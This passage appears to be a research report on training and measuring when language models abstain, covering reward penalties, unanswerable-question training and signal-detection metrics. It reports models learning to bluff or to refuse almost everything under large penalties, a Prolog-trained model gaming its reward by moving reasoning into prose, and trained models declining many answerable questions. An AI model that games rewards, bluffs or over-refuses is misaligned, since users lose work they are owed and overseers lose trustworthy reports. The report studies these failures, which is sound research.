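Organizations could use similar pipelines to apply written rules. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turns sentences about who may access what into rules that software can enforce. Its structural checks will pass a rule that names the wrong resource, as long as the resource exists. The system therefore translates each rule back into English, has a model compare it with the original sentence, and flags possible mismatches. A person must clear every flag before the rules take effect, so the system refers uncertain translations to a human instead of refusing them.

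A system that uses formal rules can still give an answer when information is missing. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) translates policies into a logic that allows default assumptions. If a user's query leaves out some of the facts, the system returns the most likely outcome. For example, if a refund policy treats goods as undamaged unless someone says otherwise, a customer who never mentions damage would get a definite answer. The policy's author may have intended this, but where the policy sets no such default, the system's answer would be a guess.

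### Research agents that check their own prose

Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini 3 Deep Think model, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia's method as a loop of drafting, checking and correcting a solution. Aletheia does not rely on a proof checker like Lean for the final decision.

In February 2026 DeepMind entered Aletheia in First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Feng, Jung and colleagues report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) that it solved six, according to a majority of the experts consulted on each, who disagreed only on Problem 8. On the other four, it either returned "No solution found" or ran out of time, according to InfoQ (2026). Only returning "No solution found" is a decision to abstain, but neither outcome gave a user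 a convincing wrong proof. DeepMind's researchers called this self-filtering "one of the key design principles of Aletheia".

Aletheia did less well on a much larger set of problems. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and then listed as unsolved. Aletheia offered solutions to 212 and declined to answer the rest, about 70%. Mathematicians were able to grade 200 of the solutions and found that 137 were wrong, 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, and 13 were correct as intended.

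Aletheia seems to have solved few of these problems, so even a good filter would have had to pick out a few correct proofs from many wrong ones. Still, a prose system with a checker clearly doesn't abstain the way a formal one does. Lean would have rejected the 137 wrong proofs if the formal statements were accurate. It might not have rejected the other 50, because a model can misread a question as easily in Lean as in prose.

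Making the prose check stricter brings back the opposite problem, in which valid proofs fail the check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examined two of Aletheia's proofs of First Proof's Problem 7. One contained a well-hidden error that Aletheia's own checking had evidently missed. The other was valid, but the study's step-by-step checker failed to validate it in three runs, partly because the proof left an assumption unstated. The checker did better once the researchers supplied that assumption and an outline of a known solution.

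Whether a prose system declines also depends on what its users ask for. The appendix to *First Proof* (2026) shows that when the organizers tried the original ten problems on two public models, their prompts stated that each question "has an answer" and asked for a "best effort". *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of ten problems in June, for which the rules required ten written solutions from each system. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built on public models returned 39 of the 40 solutions, and a technical fault caused the one omission. On seven of the problems, at least one system's solution passed. All four systems submitted a solution to Problem 4, in geometry, although none made substantial progress on it.

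## Training experiments: what teaches a model to say it does not know

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat responses that received high rewards, so a model will learn to abstain only if abstaining sometimes receives a higher reward than guessing. Under the usual verifiable-reward training, abstaining never does, because "I don't know" receives the same reward of 0 as a wrong answer.

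A trainer can change this by charging for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. The threshold for test scores then applies to training too, with λ in place of *c*. Answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the chance of being right, so it pays only if *p* > λ/(1 + λ). Here is what that means for a model that is 60% likely to be right:

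| Penalty λ | Answering pays above | Expected reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |

The model never sees *p*. It sees only rewards, and has to learn from them which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

### How to score a crash

These rewards don't cover an output with no answer in it, which is rare in prose but common with programs and formulas. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time in prose. In code it is also right 60% of the time when its program runs, but 20% of its programs crash. With λ = 1, answering in prose earns 0.2 on average. In code, the result depends on how the trainer scores a crash:

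- **As a wrong answer:** 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.04, so the model does better to write "I don't know" than to attempt a program.
- **As an abstention:** 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the model should attempt the program.

More generally, let *f* be the crash rate and *q* the accuracy of programs that run. If crashes count as wrong answers, attempting a program has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when (1 − *f*)*q* > λ/(1 + λ). If crashes count as abstentions, the condition is *q* > λ/(1 + λ), however often programs crash. When crashes count as wrong answers, a model could therefore learn to abstain more in code than in prose just because its code is buggy, without being any better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

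Counting crashes as abstentions causes a different problem. Broken code then carries no penalty, so training gives an unsure model no incentive to write "cannot be determined" instead of a program that fails. If training also rewards abstaining on unanswerable questions, broken code would receive the full reward on them. Scoring crashes below deliberate abstentions but above wrong answers would lessen both problems.

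### Raising the penalty for wrong answers

*Honesty over Accuracy* tests the three-part reward, which it calls Reinforced Hesitation. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 logic puzzles, using a different λ in each training run. In each puzzle, the model had to work out which characters were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. Every puzzle has an answer, so the only good reason to abstain is that the puzzle is too hard for the model.

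With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With λ = 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. The paper reports an error rate below 2% for this model, but its results on held-out puzzles (77.5% correct and 19.5% "I don't know") imply about 3%. By either figure, errors fell by far more than correct answers did, which dropped from about 84% to 77.5%.

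Some of this caution came from the limit on reply length rather than the logic of the puzzles. Replies could not exceed 4,096 tokens, and before training about 90% of replies to hard puzzles exceeded that limit. The reward for a cut-off or malformed reply was −1.5λ, worse than for a wrong answer, and the prompt instructed the model to write "I don't know" if it couldn't finish in time. So giving up early on a hard puzzle made sense even if a longer attempt would have solved it.

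A further test supports this. Whenever the λ = 1 model abstained, the researchers asked it again, up to 64 attempts in all. Correct answers rose to 92.5% and abstentions fell to 0.5%; the remaining 7% were wrong. Most of the abstentions were on puzzles that the model could solve on a later attempt.

With λ = 20, the model learned to abstain on every puzzle. This was a failure of training, because the λ = 10 model would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle under the λ = 20 penalty, while constant abstention earns none. The λ = 10 run nearly got stuck too. Partway through training, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles before falling to 10%.

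The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. All figures are percentages, and malformed replies count as wrong:

| Penalty λ in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduces wrong answers by 5.2 points and correct answers by only 0.9 points. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduces wrong answers by only 2.5 points and correct answers by 19, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

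A developer would prefer one model that adjusts to the stakes. The researchers tried to train one by stating λ in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. They also trained a model to state its confidence and applied the λ/(1 + λ) threshold afterwards. At λ = 1, this model was nearly as good as the one trained specifically for that penalty. At λ = 10, it made about as many mistakes as the separately trained model but answered only 42.7% of the problems correctly, compared with 62.9%.

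Telling an ordinary model about the penalty had even less effect. The researchers told 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. None of them abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions. On a school maths problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", added "But if forced to choose...", and gave a wrong answer. On graduate-level science questions, however, the warning raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 4.9% to 20.8%. Warnings worked much better in Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste's tests with images and documents, perhaps because many of those questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them.

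### Training on unanswerable questions

Reinforced Hesitation uses only complete questions, so it can teach a model the limits of its ability but gives it no practice at spotting a missing fact. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) included unanswerable questions in training. They found that standard reinforcement training could reduce how often models declined such questions by more than 80%. Models regained much of this ability when 10% of the training data came from SUM, a set of unanswerable maths problems, and they lost little accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to other kinds of maths problem and to factual questions.

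It is a little surprising that 10% is enough. Suppose a correct answer and a correct abstention each earn 1, and everything else earns 0. A model that couldn't tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones would average 0.1 by always abstaining. It would average more by always answering, as long as it got at least an eighth of the solvable problems right, so it would learn to answer everything. The recovery therefore suggests that the models could already tell many of the problems apart, or quickly learned to.

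*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* adds a charge for reasoning that continues after the model has noticed a gap. Its reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

where *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning and *k* is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. A judge model finds that sentence. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 5. If it writes 20 sentences and then guesses, it earns 0.125. If it writes 20 sentences and then abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 6 and abstains, it earns about 0.92.

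The experiments used three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, all trained on data in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. On average, abstention recall rose by 17.5 percentage points, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler reward that penalized every extra token shortened the reasoning further but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

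A reward for correctness alone also raised recall significantly, but lowered accuracy by 2 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from including unanswerable questions and rewarding abstention, while the efficiency term mainly saved tokens. The formula also has a loophole: a model could raise its reward by mentioning the gap later. When the researchers checked for this, the smaller models mentioned the gap at about the same point as before, and the larger one mentioned it earlier.

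### Training on a single question

If a model can already recognize unanswerable questions, it might need very little training to change how it responds to them. *AbstentionOPSD* tests this with one question, which asks for the total cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The question gives the rate after the sixteenth minute, 20 cents a minute, but not the initial rate.

The method uses two copies of the same model and no reward:

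1. The first copy gets the question alone and writes 32 attempts at it.
2. The second copy, which stays fixed, also gets an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise to abstain. It reads the first copy's attempts and assigns a probability to each possible next token.
3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's.

After ten rounds, the researchers tested the first copy without the instruction on 744 questions in maths, history and science. Each cell gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, then the percentage of answerable questions it got right:

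| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.5 / 84.7 | 47.0 / 90.6 | 47.8 / 92.1 |
| No training, instruction in prompt | 69.6 / 82.6 | 74.8 / 90.3 | 78.7 / 90.0 |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed questions | 67.1 / 85.3 | 76.7 / 90.0 | 79.0 / 91.5 |
| Trained on the payphone question | 64.1 / 83.8 | 86.1 / 87.1 | 85.9 / 89.1 |

Abstention rose by almost 40 points in the two larger models, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 to 3.5 points. The smallest model improved much less. The payphone question contains no history or graduate-level science, so the models must have learned something more general than how to handle a missing phone rate.

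In control experiments, Qwen3-4B abstained on 45.8% of unanswerable questions after training on the payphone question with its missing rate restored, no better than before training. Five short questions with missing information but no maths worked well as training examples, averaging 76.7%. Training on 672 unanswerable questions gave almost the same overall accuracy as training on the unanswerable payphone question alone. The mixed set probably did worse because the two copies already agreed on its many answerable questions.

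The result depends on which question the model is trained on, however. The researchers ranked 599 unanswerable questions by how much the two copies disagreed about them. Training on either of the two lowest-ranked questions barely changed how often the model abstained. But the payphone question, ranked 541st, gave a better result than either of the top two, so the ranking is a poor guide to which question to choose.

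### Teaching a format that rules on the question first

Models often notice missing information early and then answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tried to prevent this with a reasoning format called Judge-Then-Solve. Before solving anything, the model has to write down whether the question is answerable. A simplified reply to Paige's homework problem might look like this:

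```
Given: 43 maths, 12 science, 44 finished
Missing: how many of the 44 were maths
Conclusion: UNANSWERABLE
Answer: The question doesn't say how many maths problems she finished.
```

After UNANSWERABLE, the model must stop reasoning and abstain, and after ANSWERABLE, it solves the problem as usual. This works like a form with an escape value near the top, unlike one whose required fields leave no way to express doubt.

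Gu and colleagues first had models imitate 1,091 replies in this format. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for following the format, for acting in line with the verdict and for handling the question correctly, plus a small adjustment for length. They compared the result with a prompt that told untrained models to check for missing information, and with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct handling of the question. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. "Noticed" means that the reasoning mentioned the gap, and all figures are percentages:

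| | DeepSeek: noticed | DeepSeek: abstained | DeepSeek: correct if answerable | Qwen: noticed | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: correct if answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Prompt only | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

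DeepSeek abstained far more often with Judge-Then-Solve than with either alternative. Qwen gained only 6.6 points over the prompt, which needs no training. After training, DeepSeek also wrongly abstained on 7.6% of answerable questions and Qwen on 5.3%, up from none for both.

Gu and colleagues emphasize that their models abstained almost every time they noticed a gap. The format nearly guarantees this, because writing UNANSWERABLE ends the reasoning. The rise in how often DeepSeek noticed gaps is more impressive, since making a model look for a gap doesn't ensure that it finds one. But the experiment doesn't show that the format caused the improvement, because ordinary reinforcement learning also lacked the imitation stage and the adjustment for length. A fairer comparison would include both and leave out the verdict.

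The reward also encourages guessing on hard questions. On an answerable question, the part of the reward that covers correct handling gives 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for an abstention, so a model that identifies the question as complete but can't solve it scores better by guessing. Reinforced Hesitation trains models to abstain in that case, so a model trained with either method could abstain appropriately on one test and guess too often on another.

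### Paying for claims that no one checks

Gu and colleagues knew which of their training questions were unanswerable. A trainer who doesn't know this may have to reward some of the model's verdicts without checking them. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when this leads a model to bluff.

Suppose a model has to say whether a program has a bug. It can answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which tests can't confirm because they might have missed the bug. The model gets a reward of *r* for "buggy" with an input that works, and *b* for "correct". If it finds such an input with probability *p*, then on a buggy program it earns *b* by bluffing that the program is correct and *pr* on average by trying to find a failing input. Trying gives a higher average reward when *pr* > *b*.

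The same rule covers abstention. Adding λ to each reward in the three-part scheme doesn't change which choice is best, and it makes a correct answer worth 1 + λ, an abstention λ and a wrong answer 0. "I don't know" now has a guaranteed reward of λ, and the bluff is to claim ignorance. Answering and abstaining have equal expected rewards when λ = *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the earlier threshold solved for λ.

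Bottman and Oblomkov tried this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on school maths problems. About 70% of its answers were right before training, which puts the threshold at λ ≈ 2.3. After training with λ at about 2.9, the model still answered most problems. With λ at about 9, it answered at most 3%. With a penalty of 9, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure, but since it was right 70% of the time overall, it could presumably solve many school problems that reliably. It had learned to refuse almost everything instead of picking out the problems it could do, much like the λ = 20 model in the knights-and-knaves experiment.

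The model probably survived a penalty somewhat above the threshold because it improves during training. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation on another task, in which a model gets facts and rules and has to say whether a claim follows from them. They rewarded "it follows" without requiring a valid proof. "It doesn't follow" earned a larger reward, but only if the model also listed everything that does follow and a program confirmed the list. For comparison, they also tried rewarding "it doesn't follow" at random, at the rate at which the model's lists had been right before training.

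With *pr*/*b* at 0.95, which slightly favours bluffing, all four models whose lists were checked began to bluff but then recovered, ending 68–85% honest. Checking rewarded only valid lists, so these models got better at writing them, and honesty came to bring a higher reward than bluffing before it had disappeared. All four models in the lottery collapsed into bluffing, because writing better lists did not raise their reward.

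Increasing the reward for the honest verdict helps only up to a point. When the researchers raised *pr*/*b* to 3 in the programming task, the share of correct programs that two models recognized fell from 80% and 74% before training to 45% and 52% afterwards. The models had learned to report bugs that weren't there. Too large a reward for abstaining could produce needless abstentions in the same way.

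A safer approach is to reward a verdict only when it comes with evidence that a program can check. With this kind of reward for both verdicts, the models in the facts-and-rules task stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout training. Formal notation has an advantage here because a program can't test an "I don't know" written in prose. For Paige's homework, a model could support "cannot be determined" with two sets of numbers that give different answers, and a solver could confirm that both fit the formulas. The approach still depends on an accurate translation, and it doesn't cover every kind of ignorance. For example, no solver can confirm that a model doesn't know someone's birthday.

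### When training hollows out a format

A solver can catch a gap only if the model passes it the actual problem, and training can remove the model's incentive to do that. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve school maths problems with Prolog. In this programming language, the user states facts and rules, and the software derives what follows.

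They measured how often the answer was right and how often the program had real structure, meaning at least one rule or fact of the model's own besides the final command, and at least one arithmetic constraint. These are the results with the same prompt and one attempt per problem, in percent:

| Training | Correct | Real structure |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference programs | 21.6 | 64.3 |
| Reward for correct answers, valid syntax and layout | 85.3 | 1.1 |
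| Further rewards for structure and similarity to reference programs | 64.3 | 66.9 |

The model that earned its reward mainly for correct answers moved its reasoning into prose and used Prolog only for the last step. For Paige's problem, it might reason its way to 11 as GPT-4 did, then write:

```prolog
solve(11).
```

Prolog would return 11. It never receives the formulas that could have exposed the gap, so the pipeline still looks formal, but there is no longer a reason to expect more caution from it. Mellgren and colleagues didn't include unanswerable questions or measure abstention, so this consequence is inferred from how the programs changed.

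The drift into prose can be avoided. With up to 20 attempts per problem, the version with rewards for structure got 83.7% right, close to the best accuracy of 89.9%, and 89.6% of its programs had real structure. A stricter prompt, which required the model to write every number as a named fact, kept real structure in 94.7% of programs even with the simpler reward, but accuracy fell to 66.9%.

The pipeline retried until a program returned a number, which causes another problem for abstention. With the stricter prompt, 11% to 16% of the failed attempts left a variable without a value, usually because the program didn't contain enough information to determine it. That was the model's mistake on these answerable problems, but it would be the correct result on Paige's problem, and the pipeline would discard it and retry until it got a number.

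### Does learned caution carry over?

Training that makes a model abstain more can also make it abstain on questions it could answer. *DeclineCraft* compares three models that other researchers had trained to abstain with the models they started from. Its questions are about the video game Minecraft, and the models can look up passages from an older copy of a reference site. One of the trained models, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its starting model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The search had found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing documents can't explain most of its refusals to answer them.

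The other two models also abstained more and attempted fewer answerable questions. When the researchers plotted all three against the 27 models from their main tests, the three fell on or near the best trade-off those models had reached between the two rates, but not beyond it. A model without the special training could have provided about as good a balance at that level of caution.

This is much less encouraging than the payphone experiment, where the larger models abstained almost 40 points more with only a small loss of accuracy. The difference may come from the tests. Most of the unanswerable questions in the payphone experiment lack a detail that the answer depends on, as the training question did. In DeclineCraft, the question is complete, but the missing fact is in a document the model doesn't have. A model could learn to spot missing details in a question and still, when the question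 is complete, decline without distinguishing well between facts it knows and facts it doesn't.

It is also unclear whether abstention learned in one reasoning format carries over to another, because none of these studies trained a model in one format and tested it in another. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* trained and tested models only with free-text replies, and its limitations section leaves open whether the gains would extend even to multiple-choice questions.

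Caution learned in prose could carry over to code if training changes how readily a model commits to an answer. Such caution has carried over between subjects, from a question about a payphone to history and from altered maths problems to factual questions. But the models were still reasoning in prose. A model that has learned to end its prose with "I don't know" may not have learned to leave a variable unset, write a branch that prints "cannot be determined", or avoid adding a convenient assumption to its formulas. Judge-Then-Solve might transfer more easily, because the model could write its verdict before starting on a program or a set of formulas, but Gu and colleagues tested it only with solutions in prose.

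## How to measure abstention fairly across formats

Adding one sentence to a prompt can make a model abstain more than four times as often. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models. The prompt told them that a right answer scored 1 point, abstaining scored 0.75 and a wrong answer scored nothing. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. On average, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%.

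The size of the reward for abstaining had little effect on how often the models abstained. With the extra sentence in place, raising the reward from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one point. Without it, the higher reward made them abstain slightly less. The models also withheld many answers that were worth giving. At the 0.5 reward, they answered only 7% of the questions. Moon used each model's own assessment of its answers to estimate how likely they were to be right. If the models had answered whenever that estimate exceeded 50%, they would have answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers would have been correct.

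Formats often include an equivalent of Moon's sentence. A form that accepts `null` gives the model an explicit way to abstain, and so does a programming prompt that mentions printing "cannot be determined". If the free-text prompt has no such option, a researcher may attribute a difference in abstention to the notation when the option caused it.

### Telling questions apart, or just abstaining more

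Signal detection theory comes from psychophysics, where researchers use it to study how people decide whether they have seen or heard something faint. It separates how well someone detects a signal from how ready they are to report one. For abstention, the signal is that a question is unanswerable.

We can picture each question as producing a doubt score, with the model abstaining when the score passes a cut-off. Unanswerable questions tend to score higher than answerable ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. The criterion is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, so a model with a low criterion abstains readily.

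Two rates are enough to estimate both. Let H be the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and F the share of answerable ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*k* = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Most papers write the criterion as *c*, but this report uses *k* because *c* already stands for the penalty for a wrong answer.

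Take two invented formats:

| | Abstained, unanswerable (H) | Abstained, answerable (F) | d′ | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 60% | 10% | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Format B | 80% | 26% | 0.84 + 0.64 = 1.48 | −0.10 |

B's abstention recall is 20 points higher than A's, but B is no better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. If a prompt made A abstain more readily, so that it also abstained on 80% of the unanswerable questions, the theory predicts that it would abstain on about 24% of the answerable ones, much like B.

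B could still be more useful than A. If there are 100 questions of each kind and every answer to an answerable question is right, B makes 20 fewer guesses than A and gives 16 fewer correct answers, so it scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.8 times the credit for a correct one. But a developer could probably get the same result from A with a different prompt.

Two leading models differ in almost exactly this way in *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tool-use tasks. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other contains a single change that makes it wrong to proceed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar discrimination (d′ of 1.78 and 1.73) but very different criteria (0.47 and 0.01). These figures imply that GPT-5.5 abstained on about 66% of the tasks where it should have and 9% of those where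 it shouldn't have, while Opus abstained on about 80% and 19%. Comparing only recall would therefore make Opus seem better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

Models can also differ in discrimination. In the same test, d′ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's V4 Pro discriminated about as well as the older V3.2 but acted more readily.

Instructions mostly change the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. After accounting for the other factors, the kind of prompt explained about 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion but only 8% of that in d′. This is only indirect evidence about "I don't know" answers because the study concerns safety refusals. It also tested the three newest models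 on at most 30 requests each.

A detailed instruction can also improve discrimination. Liu and colleagues told agents to check that each request was unambiguous, consistent and achievable with the available tools, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't. Gemini 3 Flash's d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90. Opus's d′ barely changed, but Opus abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 19%. Formal formats often include similar checks, such as listing every known quantity before starting, so a fair comparison would put the same checks in the free-text prompt.

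### Three ways d′ can mislead

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that the criterion depends on the mix of examples in a test, so criteria estimated from different tests can't be compared. For example, a researcher can't compare the criterion for programs from one paper with the criterion for prose from another.

Rates of 0% and 100% are also a problem, because z is infinite there. The usual correction adds half an abstention to the count and one question to the total. With 40 abstentions in 40 attempts, H becomes 40.5/41, or 98.8%, and z(H) is 2.25. With 20 abstentions in 20 attempts, z(H) is 1.98, so at these extremes d′ depends partly on how many questions the researcher asked.

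The most serious problem is that the formula assumes equally wide bell curves for answerable and unanswerable questions. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested a similar assumption about right and wrong answers, using the probability that three small models assigned to their own answers. The spreads were unequal in every condition, and in the main results the narrower spread was 0.52 to 0.84 times as wide as the other.

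Suppose the ratio for abstention is 0.6, with unanswerable questions having the wider spread. If format A became readier to abstain until F reached 26%, H would rise to only 74%, and its estimated d′ would fall from 1.53 to 1.28 with no change in its underlying ability. Format B's 80% would then be a real improvement, even though the simple formula gives the two formats almost the same d′. A measure called dₐ allows for this:

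dₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* × z(F)]

Here *s* is the ratio of the answerable spread to the unanswerable spread. Estimating *s* requires several points with different criteria, so a single pair of rates isn't enough.

### Comparing formats at equal coverage

A risk–coverage curve doesn't assume normal distributions, but it needs a confidence score for each answer. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban give the standard definitions in *Knowing When Not to Answer: Abstention-Aware Scientific Reasoning*. The system answers only when its confidence is at least a threshold τ, and risk is the percentage of those answers that are wrong. Raising τ from 0 to 1 traces the curve.

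Suppose a solver pipeline answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right, while free text answers 85 and gets 68 right. The solver's selective accuracy is higher, at 90% against 80%. A fair comparison ranks the free-text answers by confidence and keeps the top 60. If 55 of those are right, free text does at least as well, and the solver looked better only because it answered fewer questions. Withholding 25 free-text answers at random would leave about 48 right, so a result near 48 would mean that the confidence scores didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones and that the solver was better at choosing what to answer.

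In Moon's results, the confidence rule scored clearly higher at the 0.5 reward than the models prompted with "I abstain", mostly because it answered more questions. When Moon made both methods answer the same number of questions, and scored the same underlying answers, their accuracy did not clearly differ.

A researcher can also compare formats at the same rate of needless abstention. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) cap this rate for a system that watches a model's prose for phrases such as "without the details" and stops the model when they become too frequent. They set the limit using only answerable questions, so that the system should stop reasoning on no more than, say, 5% of them, and then measure how often it stops on unanswerable ones. Of two formats with the same F, the one with the higher H would be better.

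### When a format has no confidence score

A solver pipeline that runs once per question returns an answer or nothing, which gives one point and no curve. If the other format has a confidence score, the researcher can adjust its threshold to match the solver's coverage. Otherwise there are several ways to obtain a score:

- Run the pipeline several times and use the share of attempts that agree, as Kabra and colleagues did. This works in any notation, but a model may make the same guess every time.

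- Show the model its answer in a new conversation, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability it gives to "yes". Moon's confidence rule used this score after adjusting it on questions with known answers. The adjustment doesn't always transfer. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at the 0.75 reward, the rule scored worse than abstaining on everything.

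- With an open model, measure how strongly it leans towards answering. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) computes such a margin just before the reply begins, and its sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. For long reasoning, a researcher would probably need to measure it again just before the final answer, since the reasoning may reveal the gap.

Counting doubtful phrases, as Xie and colleagues do, works for prose but has no obvious equivalent in code. Changing the temperature is a poor way to get more points on a curve. In Cacioli's tests, it changed the model's answers, which changed both the criterion and how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

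If no score is available, the two rates are still enough to compare formats in some cases. A format with a higher H and a lower F is better, whether or not the bell-curve assumption holds. When one format is higher on both, as B is, it should at least do better than withholding the other format's answers at random. Withholding half of A's answers at random would raise H from 60% to 80%, but it would also raise F from 10% to 55%. B reaches the same H with an F of 26%, so its extra abstentions are far better than random.

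### An experiment that separates the causes

A good experiment would vary notation, executor and escape value separately. Not every combination is possible, because an interpreter can't run prose. That leaves five pipelines:

| Notation | Executor |
|---|---|
| Prose | Model |
| Program | Model |
| Program | Python |
| Logical formulas | Model |
| Logical formulas | Solver |

Each pipeline would run with and without an escape value, for ten conditions in all. Comparing the three pipelines in which the model is the executor isolates the effect of notation. The two program pipelines should use the same programs, as in Tong and colleagues' design, and the two formula pipelines should use the same formulas, so that only the executor differs within each pair. Without an escape value, the solver pipeline would have to return the first solution it finds, even if there are others.

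The questions should come in pairs that differ by one detail. In the answerable version of Paige's homework, she finishes 44 of the 55 problems, "including all 12 science problems". The unanswerable version leaves out those words. Deleting all the context, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for their maths and science questions, makes the missing information easier to notice and the question much shorter.

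Pairs also allow a stricter score, the share of pairs in which the model handles both versions correctly. A model that always answers or always abstains gets zero. A model that abstains at random with probability *p* gets at most *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 25%. The best model in *AgentAbstain* scored 59.5%. The paired score still depends on the criterion, so it should accompany d′ and not replace it.

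An abstention on an answerable question isn't always a mistake, since the question may be too hard for the model. A separate run in which the model must answer would show which questions it can solve. The researcher can then compare how often the model abstains on questions it got right and on those it got wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly tests models on the same 1,000 answerable questions in two phases, with the option to abstain only in the second. A related measure, meta-d′, uses confidence ratings to assess how well a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies it to different confidence scales.

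Every condition with an escape value should use the same sentence to permit abstention and the same word to express it, because some models prefer certain words. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, then reworded the question so that "No" meant using it. In four of the models, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for "No". A model could similarly favour `null` over "unknown".

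Every pipeline should have the same token limit, which should cover everything the model writes, including repairs. If the researcher allows retries, the pipeline should retry only after a crash. If it also retries after the model answers "cannot be determined", it will keep running until the model guesses.

Each condition also needs several runs. When Liu and colleagues ran their test three times, Kimi K2.5's result changed between runs on 37% of the tasks where it should have abstained, though its overall paired score moved by only 3.3 points. A single run may therefore give a fair average but is unreliable for individual questions.

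### Testing differences and interactions

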